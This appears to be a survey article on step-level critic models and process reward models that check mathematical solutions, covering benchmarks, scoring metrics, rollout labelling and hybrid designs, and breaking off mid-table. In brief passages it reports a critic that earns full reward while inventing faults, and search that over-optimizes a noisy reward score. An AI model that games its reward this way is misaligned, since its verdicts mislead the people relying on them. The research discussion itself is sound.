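# Step-level critique models for mathematical and multi-step reasoning

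## What a step-level critic does

A step-level critic is a language model that checks a written solution step by step, identifies the first wrong step, and explains the error. Most work on critics concerns mathematics, and another language model usually writes the solution. Researchers use critics to choose among several attempts at a problem, tell the model that wrote a solution what to fix, provide rewards for training models to write proofs, and help people check long arguments.

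A step-level critic takes a problem and a solution cut into numbered steps, each usually a sentence or short paragraph that makes a claim. It returns the number of the first error, or a statement that there is none, along with an explanation. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test set of 3,400 solutions marked by experts, defines the error number formally. For a solution with steps s₀ to sₙ₋₁, the critic must return an index between −1 and n − 1, where −1 means that all steps are correct.

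The index is easy to score because a program can compare it with an expert's mark. The explanation is much harder to score, but it distinguishes a critic from a process reward model, which gives each step a number without a reason. Critics and process reward models are both verifiers, systems that judge whether a step or a whole solution is correct.

### A worked example

One problem in ProcessBench asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, produced a solution that runs roughly as follows, here condensed, numbered from 1 and given a closing line:

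1. Cosine repeats every 360°, so adding or subtracting 360° leaves its value unchanged.
2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Hence cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
5. Therefore n = 28.

The first error is step 3, and a good critique of it might read: "Step 3 is wrong. The identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) fails at θ = 30°, where the left side is √3/2 and the right side is −√3/2. Symmetry about 180° gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so cos 208° = cos 152° and n = 152." QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from late 2024, caught the error with the same test at 30°. But it wrongly attributed the identity cos θ = cos(360° − θ) to symmetry about 360°; the reflection that swaps those two angles is centred at 180°. A score based only on the step number would not reflect this mistake.

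A critique can also identify the right step but give the wrong reason, as in "Step 3 is wrong, because 180 − 208 is 28 and not −28." The subtraction was correct. A program that compares step numbers would give this critique full marks, but a reader who acted on it would get n = 28 again. For *MR-GSM8K* (2023), an early test on grade-school problems, annotators therefore recorded the cause of each first error as well as its location, and the evaluation compared the models' reasons with theirs. The same problem arises in training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a proof-writing model and the critic that trained it, points out that a critic rewarded only for predicting a proof's overall mark can earn the full reward while inventing the faults it lists.

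A critic raises a false alarm when it flags a correct step. For example, it might write, "Step 2 is wrong. The problem limits n to 180, so the solution may not use 208°." But step 2 correctly claims that two cosines are equal and says nothing about n. One safeguard is to make the critic show its evidence. The instructions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) require the critic to quote the exact text at fault for each error it reports and explain how the error invalidates something the solution needs. A critic would have trouble doing either for its objection to step 2.

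### Why the first error is the target

Step 4 of the example is true, since cosine is even, but it carries a false value forward, so it is unclear whether a marker should call it wrong. In a simpler case from Zheng and colleagues, a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, and every later line follows from the wrong value by valid algebra. Whether those later lines are "correct" is debatable, so Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error, whose status does not depend on any previous mistake.

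In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), annotators labelled steps only up to the first incorrect one. A second reason for stopping there was to limit their work. When there is no final answer to check against, a person judging whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway, so recording where it occurs adds little work.

Some projects do need a label for every step, so they need a rule for the steps after the first error. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022) asked annotators for the first major mistake, then counted that step and everything after it as incorrect. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a step-marked test on recent olympiad problems, fails any step that contains a mistake or derives from one. Under that rule, step 5 of the example is certainly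 wrong, and step 4 is wrong if the marker reads it as a continuation of the calculation. The two rules give different labels in a proof by cases, where an error in the first case doesn't affect the second. The critic in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) is likewise instructed to skip the steps that rely on the error but check any part that is independent of it.

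How the text is split into steps also affects which step comes first. Models place paragraph breaks inconsistently, so Zheng and colleagues had another language model re-insert them, aiming to make each step one logically complete piece of reasoning.

### When a true step counts as an error

Suppose the solution had gone straight from step 2 to "therefore n = 152". This conclusion is correct, but the solution neither justifies it nor shows that 152 is the only solution (it is, because cosine falls steadily between 0° and 180°). Whether a critic should flag such a line depends on a second marking convention, which varies a good deal in practice.

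In ProcessBench, a missing justification is an error if it affects the solution's validity, and the experts judged when it did. Hard2Verify is stricter. A claim fails if the solution does not adequately support the result it rests on, or does not apply that result properly. In one case, the annotators failed a step that invoked Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how multiples of an irrational number spread out, without giving the estimate the argument needed. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) likewise counts incomplete arguments, which omit a case or derivation, as a type of error. Shao and colleagues take a middle course and grade whole proofs on three levels: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap.

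Every proof leaves something out, so a critic has to decide which omissions count as gaps. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a critic that separates critical errors from major and minor justification gaps, and concedes that a minor gap may just be a concise argument. That critic sometimes reported gaps that no mathematician would count. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* has a more usable test. A gap counts when filling it would take real work, such as a new lemma, a missing case or a nontrivial inequality, and the critic must name the missing piece rather than just say "not shown".

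People do not share one convention either. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) removed an essential step from correct solutions to easy problems and asked people to grade them. The graders did about as well as chance. In another case, a collection of 60 vehicles has twice as many cars as trucks, and the solution describes the number 20 in invented jargon and calls it "axiomatically mandated". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks, which Sun and colleagues class as rationalizing a flaw. That classification is arguable, because the solution does state that 20 is the number that makes 60 when added to its double. Some markers would accept a statement of the condition an answer satisfies as a compressed derivation, while others would not count it as a derivation at all.

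A critic's score can depend on which human grades count as correct. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared critics with human grades on a seven-point scale, first counting only a 7 as correct and then also accepting a 6. The scores changed for most models, although the proofs and critics were the same.

### How tests score critics

A critic might review 200 solutions, of which 100 contain an error and 100 are correct. It identifies the erroneous step in 60 of the flawed solutions, flags a correct step in another 20, and accepts the remaining 20. It accepts 90 of the correct solutions and wrongly flags an error in the other 10.

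Recall is the share of real errors that the critic flags, which here is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of its flags that point at real errors, which here is 60 out of 90, or 67%. Precision depends heavily on how many of the solutions are flawed. If only 20 of the 200 were flawed and the critic behaved the same way, it would raise 12 good flags and 22 bad ones, and precision would drop to 35%. On mostly sound work, a much larger share of a critic's flags will therefore be false alarms than a balanced test suggests.

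The two most common summary scores avoid this dependence by measuring accuracy separately on flawed solutions (a) and correct ones (b). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, (a + b)/2. F1, as ProcessBench defines it, is their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which falls quickly when either number is low. Pandit and colleagues call it balanced F1, because elsewhere "F1" usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

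| Critic | Accuracy on flawed solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The critic above | 60% | 90% | 75% | 72% |
| An evenly matched critic | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A critic that accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The last row is close to how weak critics behave. When Pandit and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to find the first error, its balanced accuracy was 49.4% and its F1 was 2.5%. The balanced accuracy alone would suggest random guessing, but the F1 shows that the model found hardly any errors.

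A critic can notice that a solution is flawed without finding the faulty step. *FaithSieve* (2026) reports binary accuracy, which measures how well a critic tells valid proofs from invalid ones, and exact accuracy, which also requires it to identify the right step. The critic above has a binary accuracy of 85% (it rejected 80 flawed solutions and accepted 90 correct ones) and an exact accuracy of 75%.

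### Right answers from wrong reasoning

If a problem has a known answer, checking a solution's final answer takes far less work than reading every step, but bad reasoning can still produce the correct answer. In the cosine example, a solver who reached cos 28° and then applied the false identity a second time would get cos 28° = cos 152° and report n = 152, which is correct because the two sign errors cancel.

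A solution can reach the correct final answer despite a wrong step, and how often this happens varies with the model and the difficulty of the problem. Uesato and colleagues had people check their own models' correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems, and found at least one wrong step in 3.4% of those from the best model. The lowest rate they cite from earlier work is 14.0%. In ProcessBench, which uses solutions written by open models of 2024, the share of correct-answer solutions with a wrong step rises with difficulty, from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest olympiad set. Stronger models do better, though unevenly. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini had similar final-answer accuracy but differed sharply in how often they also gave a valid proof. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), a review of AI in research practice, reports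 that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only about 8% when graders also required the proof.

Critics can also miss flawed reasoning when the final answer is right. Sun and colleagues took solutions with right answers, introduced flaws into the reasoning without changing the answers, then had nine reasoning models grade the results. GPT-5 caught the flaw in 51.6% of cases and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, in 83.4%. When the answer was wrong as well, every model caught at least 97.4%. In their written reasoning, the models often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers agreed and accepted the steps, which may explain the misses. The 195 people in the study scored 74.5%, but only on grade-school items, so their result is only loosely comparable with the models' results.

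Comparing final answers cannot check a proof, because the statement to prove is given at the start and only the argument is in question. Proofs are also hard for people to check. The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level expertise, but they hesitated over olympiad solutions when they were unsure of the correct approach, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Even then, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators out of five agreed. A proof of an open problem has no reference solution to compare it with. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes AI-written research proofs as "fluently wrong", meaning that they read well but everything else in them depends on a few unjustified claims. An overall impression of quality is little help in finding such errors, so a person or a model has to check the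 individual steps.

### A short history

The first verifiers judged outcomes. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model to predict whether a solution would reach the right final answer, and noted that some flawed solutions would pass. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared this approach with feedback on each step, and in 2023 Lightman and colleagues released 800,000 human step labels. Late that year *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) tested language models on finding the first mistake. They did badly, though they could often correct an error once told where it was. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models do much better on the same test. Written critiques became prominent in 2024. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM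 Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic at OpenAI that caught more planted bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. A few months later Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, built 76,321 training examples of step-by-step critiques for mathematics. From 2025 critics were applied to full proofs. The pipeline described in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025* included a critic, and in November Shao and colleagues used one as the source of reward for a model that reached gold-medal level on the same olympiad.

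## How critics differ from process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) reads the same numbered solution as a critic and returns one score for each step, usually between 0 and 1. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that some papers treat this score as the probability that the step is correct, and others as the probability that the solution so far will reach the right final answer. The training labels mostly determine which of the two a PRM learns.

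### How a PRM produces its scores

A PRM starts as an ordinary language model. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to predict a label for each step, as a single token after the step's last token. The step's score is the probability the model gives the label "positive". In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead replaced the part of the model that predicts the next word with a small network that outputs a number. Either way, the model scores every step in a single pass over the whole solution, without writing anything.

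Suppose a solution has T steps, yₜ is the label of step t and rₜ is the PRM's score for it. The usual training loss, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes it, is

L = −Σₜ [yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)].

For a single step, this loss is lowest when rₜ = yₜ. If similar steps are labeled 1 in some examples and 0 in others, the loss is lowest when the score equals their average label. So a PRM learns to predict the average label, whatever the label measures.

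Ranking whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them. If the steps' errors are independent, the product is the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each give about 0.60. Other projects use the lowest step score.

### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues published their human labels as PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They could see the known final answer but not a reference solution. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions.

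The researchers mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current best PRM rated highly, since the PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. Only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset reach the right answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. In smaller experiments, where a large PRM supplied the labels instead of human annotators, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling a random sample.

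Even these labels reflect more than correctness. Annotators could mark a step "negative" because it was unreasonable as well as because it was incorrect, and could mark a poor suggestion "neutral" if it was technically valid. But they judged the step itself, and didn't have to guess whether some model could finish the solution from there.

### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a second language model, the completer. It takes the problem and the first t steps and writes N completions, or rollouts, each ending in a final answer. A program compares these answers with the known one. The label for step t is

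cₜ = (completions that reach the known answer) / N.

A step's soft label is the fraction of completions sampled from that step that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one completion does and 0 if none does. Math-Shepherd used hard labels with N = 8 completions per step, and labeled about 440,000 solutions without human annotation.

Running eight completions from every step is slow. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. It runs completions from the middle of a flawed solution. If any of them succeeds, it searches the second half in the same way, and otherwise the first half. For a solution in 16 pieces, this takes about 4 × 8 = 32 completions instead of 16 × 8 = 128. OmegaPRM also stores the completions and searches them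 for further errors. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from the step-by-step method, and trained on a sample of 1.5 million.

Both methods need a problem with a known final answer. That rules out most proofs.

### Why a chance of success is not correctness

In the cosine example from the previous section, step 3 uses a false identity to derive cos 208° = cos(−28°). Suppose a completer continues from there eight times. Three completions reach n = 28, which is wrong. Two apply the false identity again, so the sign errors cancel, and reach 152. The other three return to the original problem, subtract 720 from 568 and also reach 152. Five of the eight answers are right, so step 3 gets a soft label of 5/8 = 0.625 and a hard label of 1, even though it is false.

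Conversely, a true step can score low when the work that follows it is hard. Suppose a solution correctly reduces its problem to finding the smallest integer x greater than 1 for which x² − 61y² = 1 has an integer solution y. The answer is 1,766,319,049, and a small model will rarely find it. If one completion in eight does, the step scores 0.125, and any threshold that accepts it also accepts the false step about cosines. If no completion succeeds, the step gets a hard label of 0.

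Sampling more completions makes the score more precise, but the score still doesn't measure whether the step is correct. With eight completions, the sampling error on a score of 0.625 is about 0.17. A larger N would shrink that error, and the score would converge on the completer's real success rate. *SCAN* (2025) likewise describes a PRM trained on rollouts as estimating the completer's potential to reach the answer from the current step.

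Sampling more completions can make hard labels less accurate. If a completer succeeds from a step with probability p, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a false step with p = 0.1, that probability is 34% at N = 4 and 81% at N = 16. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps of grade-school solutions by hand and found that the hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time at N = 4. Agreement fell as N grew, which they attribute to false positives.

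OmegaPRM's binary search has the same weakness because it assumes that no completion recovers from an error. On the cosine solution, some completions after step 3 would succeed, so the search would move on to later steps. If some completions from step 4 also recovered, the search would mark step 5, "therefore n = 28", as the first error.

A better completer only partly helps. Larger completers gave better labels in the Math-Shepherd tests, and a strong one would solve the equation above more often. But it would presumably also recover from more incorrect steps, especially if it is a reasoning model that rechecks its work.

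Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters. They labelled the steps in 860,000 samples in two ways, by rollouts and by asking a language model to judge each step. They trained one PRM on each set of labels and a third on PRM800K. The table shows how well the three PRMs picked the best of eight solutions and found the first error in solutions from ProcessBench, whose harder problems include a set from OlympiadBench.

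| Source of the step labels | Errors located, OlympiadBench | Correct solutions accepted, OlympiadBench | F1, average of four sets | Best-of-8 accuracy, average of seven tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts | 12.7% | 41.3% | 40.1% | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 24.7% | 97.1% | 46.5% | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 35.7% | 87.3% | 56.5% | 64.9% |

The comparison between rollouts and the judge is cleaner because both used the same solutions. On olympiad problems, the PRM trained on rollouts rejected more than half of the correct solutions, as one would expect if correct steps in hard problems get low labels. On grade-school problems, where a completer can usually finish from a sound step, the same PRM beat the one trained on the judge's labels. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's own labels didn't follow this pattern. It accepted 93.8% of the correct olympiad solutions but located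 only 7.4% of the errors.

The order is reversed in the last column. The differences there are small, and majority voting among the eight answers did better than all three PRMs, at 66.2%. The reversal still makes sense, because best-of-8 selection is scored only on the final answer, so a PRM is not penalized for accepting bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

The two meanings of a step score also require different ways of combining scores. If a solution has a 0.6 chance of success after each of its ten steps, the product of the scores is 0.006, but the chance of success is still 0.6. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score ranks solutions better than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product and the minimum work better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

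### Where PRMs are the better tool

An estimate of the chance of success is still useful. Wang and colleagues deliberately defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. *AgentPRM* (2025), which concerns models that act in an environment over many turns, also defines its reward as expected future success. An action such as opening a web page is neither true nor false, so it is natural to score it by its likely effect on the task.

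In beam search, a model extends several partial solutions at once, and a PRM decides which ones to keep. A typical setting keeps 4 partial solutions and tries 12 continuations of each, so every step requires 48 judgements. A critic that wrote 200 words about each would produce 9,600 words per step, while a PRM produces 48 numbers. A PRM may also be right to give a low score to a correct step that the model can't build on, because that step is of little use to the search.

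*Learning Planning-based Reasoning by Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (2024) gives two reasons to train a PRM rather than run rollouts during the search itself. Simulating from every step would take far too much compute, and the estimates would be noisy. A trained PRM replaces the simulations with a single forward pass, having learned from many simulations during training.

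PRMs are also good at choosing among many finished solutions. With up to 1,860 samples per problem, the PRM of Lightman and colleagues picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the 500 test problems, and its lead over majority voting grew with the number of samples. Gains elsewhere are smaller. Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM raised Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4% on the same 500 problems, but majority voting over 64 samples already reached 67.2%, so the PRM added about two points.

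A noisy score becomes less reliable the harder a search optimizes it. The top-scoring candidate out of 48 is quite likely to be one that the PRM scored too highly. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) shows that this can lead the search to a dead end even when good continuations are available. It proposes keeping partial solutions that remain competitive when the scores shift within a plausible range, which improved PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average without retraining.

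### What a written critique adds and what it costs

A reader can check the reason a critic gives for its verdict. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan et al., 2025) includes a solution to a problem about two numbers x and y, both greater than 1. One step correctly claims that certain logarithms are positive. The critique marks the step as incorrect on the grounds that the sign of log_y x depends on x and y. A reader can quickly see that this is wrong, because the logarithm of a number above 1 to a base above 1 is always positive. A PRM score of 0.2 for the same step would have been just as wrong, but it would have come with no reason to check.

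A critic can also use more computation on judgements that need it. It can write out a calculation, try a special case (such as θ = 30° in the cosine example) or rederive a result before giving a judgement, whereas a PRM has to detect even subtle errors in a single pass over the text.

A critic's criteria are also written in words, so a user can tell it to ignore minor omissions, or to report a gap only if it can name the missing lemma. A PRM's standard is implicit in its labels, and changing it usually means relabelling and retraining. PRM800K users can make one small adjustment by counting neutral steps as either good or bad when they score a solution.

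Critiques are longer than PRM scores and take more time to produce, because a language model writes them one token at a time. Xu and colleagues allow up to 4,000 tokens of critique on top of 8,000 tokens of reasoning. A more serious problem is that critics invent errors, so their explanations are an advantage only if someone checks them. PRMs also give low scores to sound steps, but a critic that does so supplies an argument for its mistake, and a person or model that trusts the argument may change a step that was right.

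### Models that combine the two

The boundary between critics and PRMs has blurred. One hybrid uses a critic to make the training data for an otherwise ordinary PRM. Zhang and colleagues kept a rollout-labelled solution only if a prompted language model, acting as the critic, located the error at the same step. About 40% of the data survived, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the critic's labels. The critic runs only while the training data is being made, so the PRM stays fast in use.

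The PRM of Lightman and colleagues predicts a label immediately after a step, while a generative verifier first writes an assessment and then gives its verdict. If a search needs a numerical score, it can use the probability the verifier assigns to the word "correct" when giving its verdict. Xu and colleagues cite ThinkPRM (2025), which writes a chain of reasoning that critiques and justifies each step. By the definition used here, such a model is a critic when it locates the error and explains it, even if its name contains "PRM". It also has most of a critic's drawbacks, including the time it needs to write.

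Stepwise Think-Critique uses one model to both solve a problem and critique its own steps. After each step, the model writes a short justification and a mark of 1 or 0, then continues. Xu and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on critiques by GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and correct marks for the final answer. Users can switch the critiques off to save tokens.

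The original model averaged 41.2% on five mathematics tests. The trained model averaged 49.6% when it wrote critiques and 48.3% when it didn't, so writing critiques while answering added only 1.3 points. Training with critiques may have contributed to the rest of the gain, but reinforcement learning on correct answers alone often improves small models too, and the comparison with the original model doesn't separate the two effects.

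The quality of the critiques is mixed. The model recognized 10.5% of the wrong steps on AIME 2024 competition problems before reinforcement learning and 58.4% after it, as judged by GPT-5, but the share of wrong final answers that it recognized as wrong fell from 99.5% to 68.3%. Xu and colleagues conclude that it is hard to get both strong reasoning and strong critique from one model. This may be partly due to size, since they tested only a small model. Choosing among answers that the model had marked correct still beat majority voting by 10.0 to 26.7 points on the same problems.

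A newer proposal stays with numbers but changes what they mean. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it a few steps later, and labels that stop at the first error can't represent this. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, treat the solution as being in one of two states after each step: valid, or containing an unresolved error. For step t, their PRM estimates a break probability αₜ, that the step spoils a valid solution, and a repair probability βₜ, that it fixes a spoiled one. If pₜ is the probability that the solution is valid after step t, then

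pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)βₜ, with p₀ = 1.

Suppose the cosine solution has p = 0.95 after step 2. Step 3 introduces the false identity, with α = 0.9 and β = 0, so p falls to 0.095. The solver then adds a step that tests the identity at 30°, rejects it and derives cos 208° = cos 152°. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.8 for this step, p rises to about 0.82. A critic asked for the first error should still name step 3. The score p is the probability that the argument so far contains no unresolved error, not the probability that the latest step is true or that the solver will reach the answer.

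Because every pₜ depends on the steps before it, a label on the final state also trains the earlier estimates. Gan and colleagues could therefore combine a fifth of PRM800K with a larger set of solutions labelled only as correct or incorrect overall. When they removed the human step labels, best-of-N accuracy fell only from 74.4% to 74.2%, but the score for finding errors on ProcessBench fell from 65.8% to 56.2%. When they removed the whole-solution labels instead, beam search fell most, by 12.5 points. These results agree with those of Zhang and colleagues that outcome-based labels are much more useful for choosing solutions than for locating errors.

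The repair estimates rest on weaker evidence than the break estimates. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so it has almost no examples of recovery, and the model has to infer most repairs from solutions that contain an error but still end correctly. Some of those solutions may contain two errors that cancel rather than a repair. Gan and colleagues reduce this risk by using whole-solution labels that a language-model judge had already filtered. As a test, they also used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to label about 10,000 pairs of steps, and repair scores were generally higher where it identified a real recovery. Setting the repair probability to zero lowered performance by 3.3 points in beam search but only 1.3 on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error and later repairs matter less.

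## Tests on competition solutions marked by human experts

To measure how well a verifier finds errors, researchers need solutions whose errors are already known. Competition problems suit this purpose because experts can consult the official solutions and language models still make mistakes on them. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify use such problems. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added IMO-GradingBench, a set of proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*.

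| Test | Solutions | Who wrote them | What the experts marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProcessBench (December 2024) | 3,400 | Twelve open models of 2024 | The first wrong step |
| Hard2Verify (October 2025) | 200, on 80 problems | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | Every step |
| IMO-GradingBench (November 2025) | 1,000, on 30 problems | Internal Google DeepMind models | The whole proof, from 0 to 7 |

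### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues took their problems from four public test sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (school competitions), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (harder competitions, up to olympiad level). For each set, they chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Because many right answers were reached through wrong steps, more than half of the solutions contain errors, including 759 of the 1,000 from Omni-MATH.

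The table gives the F1 scores of some of the verifiers they tested in December 2024.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd (PRM) | 47.9% | 29.5% | 24.8% | 23.8% | 31.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (PRM) | 70.8% | 53.6% | 22.9% | 21.0% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K (PRM) | 68.2% | 62.6% | 50.7% | 44.3% | 56.5% |
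| GPT-4o (critic) | 79.2% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 53.5% | 61.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (critic) | 88.0% | 78.7% | 57.8% | 61.3% | 71.5% |
| o1-mini (critic) | 93.2% | 88.9% | 87.2% | 82.4% | 87.9% |

Zheng and colleagues prompted general models to act as critics, without training them for the task. Small chat models did very poorly (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 5.1%), but the best critics beat every PRM. The gap was widest on the hard problems, where Skywork-PRM-7B scored 50 points lower than on grade-school problems and o1-mini only 11 points lower. OpenAI trained o1-mini to reason at length before answering, which probably explains much of its lead. It led even though it answered each question only once, while the open critics answered eight times and gave the majority answer.

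### Hard2Verify

Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer, and the models that wrote its solutions are weak by today's standards. Pandit and colleagues built a test closer to how people would use a critic today. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the IMO and the undergraduate Putnam contest. Three of the strongest models of 2025 each wrote one exam-style solution per problem, and the team removed badly formatted solutions, leaving 200. About four in five of these are for open-ended problems, compared with one in ten in ProcessBench.

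Annotators, most of whom had an advanced degree, marked all 1,860 steps while referring to the official solutions, and three rounds of review followed. The work took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. The annotators judged 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on three tasks: labeling every step, judging the whole solution, and identifying the first error. These are some of the F1 scores.

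| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.8% | 89.5% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 85.5% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B (open model) | 74.6% | 83.7% | 60.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 73.4% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (PRM) | 35.5% | 64.9% | 37.3% |

Identifying the first error is much harder than the other two tasks. A critic can judge the whole solution correctly without finding the faulty step. A critic that flags the error one step late and rejects every step after that will also get nearly all the step labels right, because steps that derive from an error count as wrong too.

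Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had scored 78.3% on ProcessBench, so its first-error score more than halved. The two tests used different problems, marking standards and solution-writing models, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Pandit and colleagues describe such PRM scores as worse than random guessing, which they set at 50%, but that baseline is right for a yes-or-no question, not for picking one step out of nine. Accepting half of the solutions at random and picking a random step in the rest would give an F1 of about 10%.

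Like Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, other weak critics accept nearly every step. GPT-4.1's scores on the step-labelling task imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught only 14% of wrong ones. In one case, the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted a general claim that the solution had proved only for a single input.

Scores also depend on the wording of the task. A model can be asked to label every step, with the first "incorrect" label taken as its answer, instead of being asked for the number of the first error. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error score from 52.5% to 62.8% and GPT-5's from 69.7% to 75.7%, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2% to 33.6%. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step forces a closer reading, which helps only models that can check a step properly. A first-error score therefore measures a model with a particular prompt, and differences of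 a few points between papers mean little.

### Added computation and self-checking

Users can choose how long several of the models reason before answering. Moving from the low to the high setting raised gpt-oss-120B's step-labelling F1 from 61.5% to 74.6% and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7% to 70.9%. GPT-5's F1 rose by 12% relative to its score at the low setting.

Using the computation for repeated short checks did not help. Pandit and colleagues sampled 32 quick answers from gpt-oss-20B and took majority votes among 4 to 16 of them for each step, but the score hardly changed. They argue that checking is sequential, so thinking longer about each step helps more than making several rushed judgements. The critics' tendency to accept steps may also contribute. Voting cancels errors that vary between samples, but it can't correct a critic that overlooks the same gap in most of them.

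Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions check their own work and each other's. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were somewhat more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it themselves. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but 85.1% of GPT-5's. Both models caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in those of the other two models. Gemini may be worse at spotting its own mistakes, but its errors must also be harder to spot in general, since GPT-5 had the same difficulty. All three models found Claude Sonnet 4's errors the easiest to catch.

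### IMO-GradingBench

Luong and colleagues had human experts grade many proofs written by Google DeepMind's internal models while the company was preparing for the 2025 IMO, and published 1,000 of the graded proofs. Of the 30 problems, 18 are new ones by IMO medallists, 6 are altered from the 2024 IMO and 6 are from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts gave each proof a whole number of points from 0 to 7. To reduce noise, the test groups these grades into four labels: correct (7 points), almost correct (6), partial (1) and incorrect (0), with each other grade mapped to one of the four. Each label covers roughly a quarter of the proofs.

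The experts marked only whole proofs, so the test can't show whether a critic finds the right step. But it does separate nearly complete proofs from hopeless ones, which a test with only right and wrong solutions can't do. The test uses few problems, with about 33 proofs for each, so an error about one problem may cause a critic to misjudge many proofs. This makes the results less certain than they would be with 1,000 independent cases.

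### Scores of 2026 models

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained small critics on labels from a formal proof checker and prompted four commercial models from 2026 for comparison. They also trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on the human labels in PRM800K. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Model | ProcessBench (F1) | Hard2Verify, whole solutions (balanced accuracy) | IMO-GradingBench (balanced accuracy) |
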